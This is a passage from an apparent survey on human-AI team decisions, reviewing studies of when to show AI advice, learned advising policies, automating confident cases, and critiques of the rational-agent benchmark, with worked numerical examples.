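With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, a person who is always right when they solve a case scores 0.5 by solving it, and accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is at least 0.75. If an AI is right 74% of the time and reports 74% confidence on every case, the person ignores it and scores 0.5. A second AI is right only 72.5% of the time, but it reports 95% confidence on half of the cases and 50% on the rest, and is calibrated at both values. The person accepts its answers on the first half, averaging 0.9 per case, and solves the rest, for an overall average of 0.7. Accuracy on cases below the confidence threshold does not raise this team's score, because the person never uses the AI's answers there.

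Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximize the team's expected utility instead of the usual measure of fit. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, on credit, rearrest and hospital deaths. Expected utility, calculated from the probabilities the AI gave to the right answers, rose in most cases. But the payoffs the team would actually have received fell on all four real datasets, for both types of model. On the hospital data, for example, a linear model's expected utility rose from 0.69 to 0.76 while its actual payoff fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

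On the rearrest data and one of the credit datasets, both measures ended at exactly 0.50, which is what the person earns by solving every case alone. The new AI's confidence had apparently fallen too low for the person to accept its answers. The examples show that the most accurate AI can be the worse teammate, but this way of training did not reliably produce a better one. The tests also used a formula to simulate the person and had no human participants.

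### An experiment on pretrial release

Noti and Chen (2022) tested selective advice on real people in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. They first analyzed data from an earlier study in which people estimated a risk, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. People's first estimates were at least as accurate as the AI's in 66% of cases and more accurate in 36%. About a third of those more accurate estimates got worse after people saw the AI's.

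Noti and Chen ran an experiment with 1,096 online participants. Each read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to break the terms of release before trial. The AI was trained on 47,141 past cases. A second model, the advising policy, used the case, the participant's first answer and the AI's estimate to decide whether to show that estimate. Noti and Chen trained this policy on 6,250 estimates by 250 people in an earlier study to predict when the AI's estimate would be closer to the outcome than the person's.

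The experiment compared five conditions. The acceptance rate is how often participants adopted the AI's exact number when it differed from theirs.

| When participants saw the AI's estimate | Quadratic score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always, after a first answer | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the learned policy chose to show it | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever it was closer to the actual outcome | 0.825 | 72% |

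The learned policy showed the estimate in 37% of cases and did significantly better than always showing it. Showing it at random did worse than always showing it, so showing it less often was not enough to improve results. The AI alone scored about 0.80.

About 33% of the defendants broke their terms, so the no-signal baseline of answering "30%" every time would have scored about 0.78. Participants with the learned policy scored the same. Using the AI's estimates would have added only about 0.02 to the baseline score. Selective advice therefore mostly kept people from doing worse than a constant guess.

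The last condition is also a poor guide to what better training could achieve. If a participant's estimate is 40% and the AI's is 30%, the AI's is closer only if the defendant complied. Showing the AI's estimate therefore reveals the outcome, which would not be available to a real policy.

The value of the learned policy also depends on which mistakes matter most. Noti and Chen counted estimates above 30% as "high risk". Under the learned policy, participants rated 23% of compliant defendants high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they also rated 51% of violators low risk, compared with 42% under constant advice. A court that worried mainly about violations might prefer constant advice.

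Seeing less advice also helped people keep some of their own judgment. Without advice, participants estimated the risk as zero in 10.5% of cases, and those estimates were more accurate than their estimates on average. The AI never predicted zero, and participants who always saw its advice almost never did either. Under the learned policy, participants estimated zero in 11.0% of cases.

### Attention costs and personal habits

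The learned policy was based only on whether the AI was likely to be more accurate than the person. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) also considers whether the person would accept the advice and how much effort a disagreement would take. Its system learns a set of "if … then" rules and shows a rule's recommendation only if the person is at least 50% likely to accept it. The rules also serve as explanations, since each one states the features behind the advice.

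A fixed cutoff of 50% can hide advice that a person would seldom accept but would gain a lot from. The same team's later version, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, replaces it with a comparison of costs and benefits. If the AI disagrees with the person, the expected loss from showing the advice is

t · (loss from the AI's answer) + (1 − t) · (loss from the person's answer) + α,

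where t is the probability of acceptance and α is the cost of working through the disagreement. The software shows the advice only if this is less than the expected loss from the person's answer alone. If every mistake costs 1, that means

t(2q − 1) > α.

With α = 0.1, a person who accepts half of the advice should see it if q is above 0.60, and a person who accepts a fifth of the advice should see it if q is above 0.75.

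This is the display rule with a and b both equal to t. The software estimates t from the person's confidence and the AI's, so for any given pair of confidence levels it treats right and wrong advice as equally persuasive. It will therefore show too little advice to a physician who can spot a bad recommendation by looking at the scan.

The software first needs a trial period in which mistakes do no harm, so that it can learn a person's habits by recording their answers, their confidence and whether they accept advice. It then builds its set of rules, starting with none and keeping changes that reduce the total loss. In both papers, Wolczynski and colleagues report that this approach did better than the alternatives, including when the estimates of acceptance were imperfect. But they simulated the people in these comparisons, so the results show that the method works if people behave as simulated,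 but not whether real experts would benefit.

### Selecting the kind of help

Software can choose which kind of help to give, not just whether to give advice. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used four kinds, including an explanation without a recommendation, which leaves the person to draw the conclusion, and help that appears only on request.

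First, 142 people made a series of decisions about prescribing exercise and received randomly chosen kinds of help. A learning algorithm then used these records to estimate which kind of help would lead to the best results in each situation, counting later decisions as well as the current one. A situation included how uncertain the AI was and how much the person enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. One set of policies for choosing help aimed to make decisions accurate, and another aimed to help people learn, which was measured by questions after the task.

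In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the policies that aimed for accuracy led to significantly more accurate decisions than any other form of support, and even to complementary performance. Learning was harder to improve, as the policy that aimed for it did better than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment and only for people with a low need for cognition. These people also rarely asked for help when it was available on request, so a button that reveals an explanation may do little for them. Because the policies mixed several kinds of help, the comparison does not show how much the explanations contributed.

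A policy learned from other people's records may not suit a new user. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces Modiste, a tool that learns about each person during the task. It starts with an estimated error rate of 50% for every kind of support. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the person's error rate on similar cases with the kind of support they saw. It then usually picks the kind with the lowest estimated error, but sometimes tries one it has less data on.

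Bhatt and colleagues tested the tool on 80 people. In one task, participants classified images with no help, a model's prediction or the labels given by several other people. In the second task, they answered questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from an early OpenAI language model. The researchers conclude that personal policies are useful when different people benefit from support on different cases. In simulations where everyone needed the same support, the tool did about as well as always giving the best kind of support. The method could also choose when to show an explanation, but these tasks did not test that. It also needs to be given the right answer soon after each decision, which is rarely possible in medicine or lending.

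Another option is to show all of the advice and teach people when to use it, which raises a or lowers b instead of hiding advice in the cases where b does damage. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote software that finds groups of cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group, and people study the descriptions before they start. This training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy images, but had no effect on multiple-choice questions. On those questions, showing untrained people a recommendation about whether to use the AI made them less accurate.

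### Automation compared with assistance

All of these methods leave the final decision to a person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also let the AI decide some cases alone. To find the best arrangement, they show people x, the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and measure V(x), how often people then classify the statement correctly. They call V a *sufficient statistic* because, under their main assumption, a designer needs to know nothing else about how people think.

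The assumption is that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, whatever its wording and whatever the software shows in other cases. If the software gives the same message for several values of x, people should then be as accurate as if they had seen the average of those values. Silence also counts as a message, and its x is the average over the cases where the software is silent.

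The AI alone would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so it should decide wherever this exceeds V(x). In the remaining cases, the software should show the exact probability if V is convex, because merging several values into one message can't raise average accuracy. If V is concave over some range, a vaguer message or no message can raise average accuracy there.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. Participants saw probabilities from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a better chance of a $20 prize for more accurate probabilities. The table gives three points on the estimated curve.

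| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who see it are right | AI alone is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

People improved on the AI when it was unsure, but they would have done better to copy it when it was confident. The curve was approximately convex. Agarwal and colleagues therefore predicted that the best policy would let the AI decide when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and show people the probability in all other cases.

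They tested this and four other policies on a new group of 2,000 people, who judged eight statements under each policy. For comparison, the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide, with one of three broad probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide, with the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
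| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Automating the confident cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with showing people every probability. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, because they no longer saw the automated ones. Showing the AI's probability on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, so the benefit on this task came from dividing the work rather than from people and the AI working together on the same statement.

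If a person must make every decision, the results favour showing the AI's probability every time, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points over no advice. This seems to conflict with the pretrial experiment, where selective advice did better than constant advice. One difference is that Noti and Chen's policy took each person's first answer as an input. In the fact-checking data, however, even a statistical model that combined people's reported probabilities with the AI's reached only 75.3%, so a first answer would have added little to the best policy. The fact-checkers also saw a probability with every statement they judged, so the experiment did not test showing it for only some statements.

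The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people who weren't shown the AI's probability. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. This mildly violates the assumption, and a larger violation is likely where people and the AI examine the same evidence, as when a radiologist and an AI read the same scan.

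Agarwal and colleagues also estimated why the fact-checkers failed to follow confident advice, and found that they gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but trusted their own research too much. Correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI would add only 0.1 points. By contrast, the radiologists who read chest X-rays gave the AI too little weight. The analysis of the fact-checkers was not preregistered, but it suggests that a warning about their own judgment might help them more than an explanation of the AI's.

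The method can also predict what happens when the AI improves. In the August 2026 revision, the team replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model that had web access. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the newer model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement with the AI's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

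No new participants took part, so these figures assume that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to one from GPT-4o in 2024. The researchers also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

### When hiding advice changes how people respond

The display rule depends on a and b, which the software can estimate only from cases where it shows advice. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, estimating a to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 92 disagreements in which the AI is right, and estimating b as precisely takes about 96 in which it is wrong. In the data for the hybrid confirmation tree, the AI disagreed with the person and was wrong in about 13 of every 100 cases. At that rate, the software would have to show advice on about 740 cases to estimate one person's b. Most of the methods therefore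 use data from other people or assume that acceptance depends on only a few things, such as confidence.

Hiding advice also affects how people interpret silence. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, and the AI is right 95% of the time on half of the cases and 65% on the other half, with independent errors. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the software should show disagreements from the first half, where q is 0.89, and hide those from the second, where q is 0.44. It also shows nothing when the AI agrees with the person. Someone who takes silence for agreement will think their answer has a 90% chance of being right, but the actual chance is 81%, because about a quarter of the silences hide a disagreement. A physician who is overconfident for this reason might skip a follow-up test.

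The advice shown under this policy is more accurate than before. In this example, the AI is right in 63% of all disagreements but in 89% of those where its advice is shown. A sophisticated reader who knows the policy should therefore accept all the advice shown, so the old values of a and b no longer apply. A naive reader would keep treating the advice as before.

Noti and Chen found signs of such a change, but for a different reason. Among people who were shown advice at random, those who saw less of it accepted a larger share of it, although how rarely it appeared was unrelated to its quality. They call this the *scarcity effect* and suggest that people stop paying attention to advice that is always there. If so, hiding some advice helps partly by making the rest more noticeable, and values of a and b measured when advice is always shown will not predict what happens when it is shown selectively.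 Higher acceptance also raises b, so it helps only if the advice still shown is good.

With the learned policy, participants' first estimates were as good as the AI's more often as the session went on. Because the policy received each new first estimate, it could respond to this improvement, and it did so by showing less advice. But participants mostly learned to estimate more like the AI, and their estimates came only slightly closer to the actual outcomes.

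Changes in acceptance are harder to notice. If a person's b falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while a stays at 0.6, the threshold drops from 0.45 to 0.25, but software that hides everything below 0.45 will never collect data on how the person would now respond to that advice. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest monitoring performance and retraining the system when it declines. This would not detect the improvement, because performance does not decline when the software hides advice that has become useful.

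Showing a few of the hidden recommendations at random would reveal it. At q = 0.3, with the old values of a and b, each recommendation shown lowers expected accuracy by 0.17, so showing one in twenty lowers it by less than 0.01 on average across the disagreements that would otherwise be hidden. In medicine, even this would give some physicians advice that is expected to mislead them. A hospital could instead test physicians on past cases with known outcomes, if they make decisions in practice cases the same way they do for real patients.

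## Objections to the rational agent as a standard

Software that hides, simplifies or selects advice is meant to bring people closer to the rational agent's score. This is a sensible aim only if the agent is a suitable standard, which depends on four premises:

- A utility can express what the decision is for.
- Researchers can check what the true state was.
- They can estimate how the signals relate to the state.
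- The gap between a person's score and the benchmark shows what could be improved.

Someone who accepts all four premises has little reason to prefer another standard, because no other way of deciding does better on average by their chosen measure. Most objections are therefore to one of these premises.

### Goals that a score per decision omits

An explanation can help people contest a decision, hold an organisation to account or learn something they can use in later cases. Scoring each biopsy or loan decision does not measure how well an explanation serves these purposes.

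One reply is to widen the decision problem. Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants, five of them because its files show the wrong income. Appealing lowers an applicant's utility by 0.1, and raises it by 1 if the file is wrong. Without an explanation, the expected gain of 0.05 is less than the 0.1 loss, so nobody appeals. If the lender states the income it used, the five applicants can see the mistake and appeal, for a net gain of 0.9 each. The explanation is worth 0.045 per refused applicant, although it adds nothing for a loan officer who already has the file.

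Researchers can include learning by adding up scores over many decisions, as Noti and Donahue do. They can also score a whole set of decisions at once, which is necessary for goals that no score for a single patient can express, such as a hospital's goal of making needless biopsies equally common among men and women.

Another reply is to test a class of utilities. This helps when people disagree about how to weigh the outcomes, but not when the researcher has overlooked a purpose. The check that Guo and colleagues propose covers every utility that depends on the same state. In the lending example, that state would be whether the applicant repays. The applicant needs to know whether the file is wrong, so the check would miss the value of the appeal unless the researcher considered the applicant's decision separately.

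Both replies leave out some of the value of explanations. The other 95 applicants learn that their files are correct and do nothing differently, so the explanation has no value to them in these models. Many people would say that the lender still owes them a reason. A researcher could add a bonus to the utility for receiving one, but the utility would then depend on the explanation itself, and neither Blackwell's theorem nor Proposition 1 covers such utilities. The result would also depend largely on the size of the bonus. It is clearer to treat a duty to give reasons as a separate requirement that applies even when the value of information is low.

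### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the biopsy example, Guo and colleagues give "no biopsy" the same utility for ill and healthy patients because nobody finds out which patients were ill. For the same reason, a hospital's records may lack the outcomes needed to estimate the joint distribution.

Suppose physicians biopsy only the 44 patients in 100 who test positive, and find disease in 32. A researcher who used only the biopsied patients' records would conclude that 73% of patients are ill. Because every recorded test result is positive, the researcher would also conclude that the test is worthless, when its true value is 0.10.

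A rough follow-up of some of the other 56 patients would be enough to correct the estimate. If at most 32% of those patients are ill, the best policy without the test is to biopsy nobody, and the test is worth 0.10. Without any follow-up, the test's value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10.

Follow-up doesn't help when the state is a matter of judgment. In the ComplLLM experiment, the right answer was the majority vote on whether a chatbot's reply was toxic. The benchmark for such a task is the best possible score for predicting the vote, so a participant can fall short of it by disagreeing with the majority.

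### Missing knowledge on both sides

The rational agent knows the joint distribution, which participants may have had no chance to learn. A fairer standard is an agent who starts with the same information as the participants and learns from the same examples.

Suppose a physician knows that a test is right for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones, but doesn't know whether a result marked "1" indicates disease or health, and considers both equally likely. The best possible score is 0.50 at first. It rises to 0.54 after the physician sees the result and diagnosis of one past patient, and to 0.583 after five. A physician who averages 0.583 after five examples has reasoned perfectly. The remaining 0.017 gap to the full benchmark is still useful to a designer, because labeling what "1" means would close it.

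This adjustment requires the researcher to know what participants believed at the start. If the physician already suspected that "1" meant disease, the best possible score would be higher.

People can also know things that no dataset records, and then the benchmark is too low. Suppose the dataset contains only the test result, but the physician also sees the blood marker. The benchmark is 0.60, and the physician scores 0.618 by sparing the 3.6 patients in 100 who test positive but have the marker. An analyst who compared the physician's choices with the agent's would count these 3.6 decisions as failures to act on a positive test.

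Here the high score shows that the physician knows something extra. But if the physician also made mistakes that lost 0.018, the score would be exactly 0.60, and the researcher would see no room for improvement. Adding the physician's decisions to the agent's signals, as Guo and colleagues suggest, can uncover private knowledge, but only if that knowledge affects the decisions.

Estimating the benchmark adds uncertainty. In their work on reliance, Guo and colleagues treat the benchmark based on recorded outcomes as an upper estimate and the one based on clusters of similar cases as a lower estimate. Private knowledge could put the true benchmark above the lower estimate but not above the upper one, because the upper one is calculated for an agent who already knows every outcome.

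### When thinking has a price

The rational agent also chooses its actions without using any time or computation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call this *perfect rationality* and point out that no agent can achieve it outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time. A chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

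The statistician I. J. Good proposed that each decision should take into account the time and effort spent deliberating. But working out how much to think about a decision also takes thought, and may be harder than making the decision. Russell and Subramanian therefore evaluate the program that produces the decisions rather than each decision. A program has *bounded optimality* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. A simple habit can meet this standard even if it sometimes leads to a wrong decision.

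*Resource-rational analysis*, which the psychologists Lieder and Griffiths described in 2020, applies a similar idea to people. Under this approach, mental shortcuts may be the best use of limited time and attention, whereas research on biases tends to treat them as errors.

For example, suppose a physician knows the test result, but the blood marker appears deep in a long file. Software displays the marker as its explanation, which adds nothing for a rational agent who has the file. Reading the explanation costs the physician c, in the same units as the utility. It can change the decision only after a positive test, and 3.6 of the 44 patients with positive tests have the marker. Each biopsy avoided gains 0.5, so the expected gain from reading is

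0.5 × 3.6/44 = 0.041.

The physician should read the explanation after a positive test if c is below 0.041, and otherwise ignore it.

| Cost of reading | Best policy | Score | Score minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read after a positive test | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.01 | Read after a positive test | 0.618 | 0.614 |
| 0.03 | Read after a positive test | 0.618 | 0.605 |
| 0.05 | Never read | 0.600 | 0.600 |

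If reading the explanation counts as a loss of 0.05, the physician does best to ignore it, even though this leaves the physician's score 0.018 below the benchmark. A clearer explanation that reduced the loss to 0.03 would close that gap without adding any information.

People may make similar calculations when they accept an AI's answer without checking it. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which over-reliance persisted even when predictions came with explanations. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting, so over-reliance is not simply a bias.

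This argument can excuse the neglect of any explanation if researchers can simply assume that reading it had a high enough disutility. To test the claim, they have to measure that disutility or change the incentives. Doubling the stakes in the example would double the threshold to 0.082, so a physician for whom reading has a disutility of 0.05 should start reading. If the physician still never reads the explanation, the disutility does not account for the neglect.

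A benchmark for limited thinkers is also hard to construct, because nobody knows people's exact limits. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, tried to build one for chess. They compared more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 professional games with the moves of a chess program restricted to roughly the players' strength. They used a much stronger program to evaluate both sets of moves.

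Players departed from the benchmark more often both when they moved quickly and when they had little time left on the clock. Their quick moves were associated with better performance, but they played worse when short of time. Strittmatter and colleagues take the success of quick moves as a sign of intuition and experience, though players may also move quickly when a good move is easy for a person to see. A program of similar strength doesn't necessarily have the same limits as a person, so playing differently from it is not evidence of a mistake.

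### Paying attention to AI advice

In *rational inattention* models, a person chooses how closely to study a case, and reducing their uncertainty further takes more effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) use such a model in *Human and Machine* to study decisions made with a machine's help.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Let μ be the probability that the right answer is "yes" before the person studies the case, and λ the cost of attention. The formula that Boyacı and colleagues derive for how often the person answers "yes" is

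p = μ / (1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − μ) / (e^(1/λ) − 1).

If this is below 0 or above 1, the person gives the likelier answer without studying the case. With λ = 0.72 and μ = 0.4, the person answers "yes" a third of the time and is right in 80% of cases. With this λ, the person studies a case only if μ is between 0.2 and 0.8, and always stops on reaching 80% certainty.

Suppose 15% of scans show a certain finding. Without an AI, this person answers "no" every time and is right for 85% of scans. An AI then flags a quarter of the scans. Half of the flagged scans have the finding, compared with 3.3% of the rest. The person studies the flagged scans and gets 80% of them right. They answer "no" to the others and get 96.7% of those right, which raises overall accuracy to 92.5%. All of the gain comes from extra effort, because someone who saw the flags but never studied a scan would still be right for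 85% of scans.

In Boyacı and colleagues' model, even highly accurate machine input can make people work harder when their attention is most limited, for instance under time pressure. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would miss this extra work.

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) extend the analysis to other decisions and a wider class of attention costs. They prove that AI advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when the state has only two possible values, but it can when there are three or more.

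In one example, treatment is worth 1 to the 30% of patients with a mild condition, −3 to the 60% with a condition that treatment makes worse, and 3 to the 10% with a severe condition. No treatment is worth 0. The AI reveals only whether the condition is severe. With the AI, the physician treats the severe cases and no longer studies the others, even though the mild ones would benefit from treatment.

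| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the decisions | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of studying the patients | 0.244 | 0 |
| Value minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The physician is better off, but the decisions are about 18% worse. Perfect decisions would score 0.60 in both cases, so a researcher who assumed that studying took no effort would record a 0.064 increase in the misuse penalty, even though the physician has made no mistake about the AI's advice or the patients.

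Making advice easier to understand can cause the same harm. If interpreting the AI's output takes more effort than studying the patient directly, the physician ignores it and the decisions are worth 0.364. If an explanation removes the effort of interpreting the output, the value of the decisions falls to 0.300.

These results are mathematical, and Chen and colleagues did not test them on people. They suggest recording what people do after seeing advice, such as ordering tests or reviewing files, to help separate misuse from a rational reduction in effort. The distinction matters less to patients, who are harmed by a worse decision while the physician saves the effort. Chen and colleagues therefore judge decisions by their quality, without subtracting the physician's effort.

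### Recommendations that change preferences

All of these models assume that advice changes what people believe or how much they study, but not what they want. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, a recommendation also changes what the person wants to avoid, so someone can depart from the benchmark without being mistaken about the facts.

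Suppose a physician already knows that a patient's probability of disease is 0.42 when software recommends a biopsy. Skipping the biopsy is better for the patient, with an expected value of 0.50 compared with 0.42 for ordering it. But if the physician overrules the software and the patient turns out to be ill, the hospital will blame the physician, who counts this as a loss of 0.3. To the physician, skipping the biopsy is then worth only 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.374, so the physician orders it.

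A researcher who saw only the decision might conclude that the physician overestimated the risk or trusted the software too much. Asking for a probability would help, because the physician would say 42%. But the classification that Hullman and colleagues use would still count the biopsy as an optimization loss, meaning a worse action than the physician's beliefs support. The biopsy is worse for the patient, but not by the physician's own preferences.

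This case also breaks the rule that information can't have negative value, because the recommendation lowers the physician's own expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.42. The rule assumes that a person can ignore a signal without penalty, but this physician can't, because the hospital may use the recommendation against them.

More facts about the disease would not change the decision, but if an explanation showed that the software had been overcautious, the hospital might blame the physician less for overruling it. With the loss reduced to 0.1, skipping the biopsy is worth 0.458 to the physician, who then makes the best decision for the patient. The explanation would therefore help someone who is not misinformed, misoptimizing or uninformed.

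Defenders of the benchmark can reply that the patient's utility is the right measure of a medical decision, whatever the physician fears. That justifies calling the biopsy a poor decision for the patient, but not calling the physician irrational. It also suggests a different remedy, changing how the hospital assigns blame.

### Bound, diagnosis and verdict

Researchers use the benchmark to set an upper bound on scores, to diagnose why people fall short, and to judge whether a person is rational. The objections affect these uses differently.

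| Objection | Upper bound | Diagnosis of losses | Verdict on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility omits a goal | Holds for the goals it includes | May count pursuit of another goal as a loss | Requires the person's own goals |
| Outcomes are missing or disputed | May be too high or too low | May be wrong | May be wrong |
| Participants could not learn the distribution | Holds, but may be out of reach | Mixes ignorance with misuse | Unfair |
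| People have unrecorded knowledge | May be too low | May count good decisions as errors | Unfair |
| Thinking takes effort | Holds for decision quality | Mixes saved effort with misuse | Requires the cost of thinking |
| Advice changes preferences | Holds for the chosen utility | May mistake fear of blame for error | Requires the person's preferences |

The rational agent is easiest to defend as an upper bound, because the bound does not depend on any assumption about how people think. It requires only a suitable utility function, accurate data and a complete list of what people can see.

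Even when a loss is measured accurately, its cause can remain unclear. For example, Guo and colleagues note that people may follow an AI in the wrong cases because they misjudge the AI's chance of being right or because they misjudge their own. Showing people the AI's accuracy would address the first problem, and showing them their own past accuracy would address the second. Finding the cause requires more measurements, such as people's beliefs and the time they spend.

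Judging whether a person is rational requires the most evidence. The physician who never reads the explanation scores 0.600 against a benchmark of 0.618, so no display of the test and the marker could add more than 0.018. The physician's decisions show that the whole loss comes from patients who test positive and have the marker. Whether the physician was irrational depends on whether the effort of reading the explanation would have amounted to less than 0.041, and the scores don't measure that effort.
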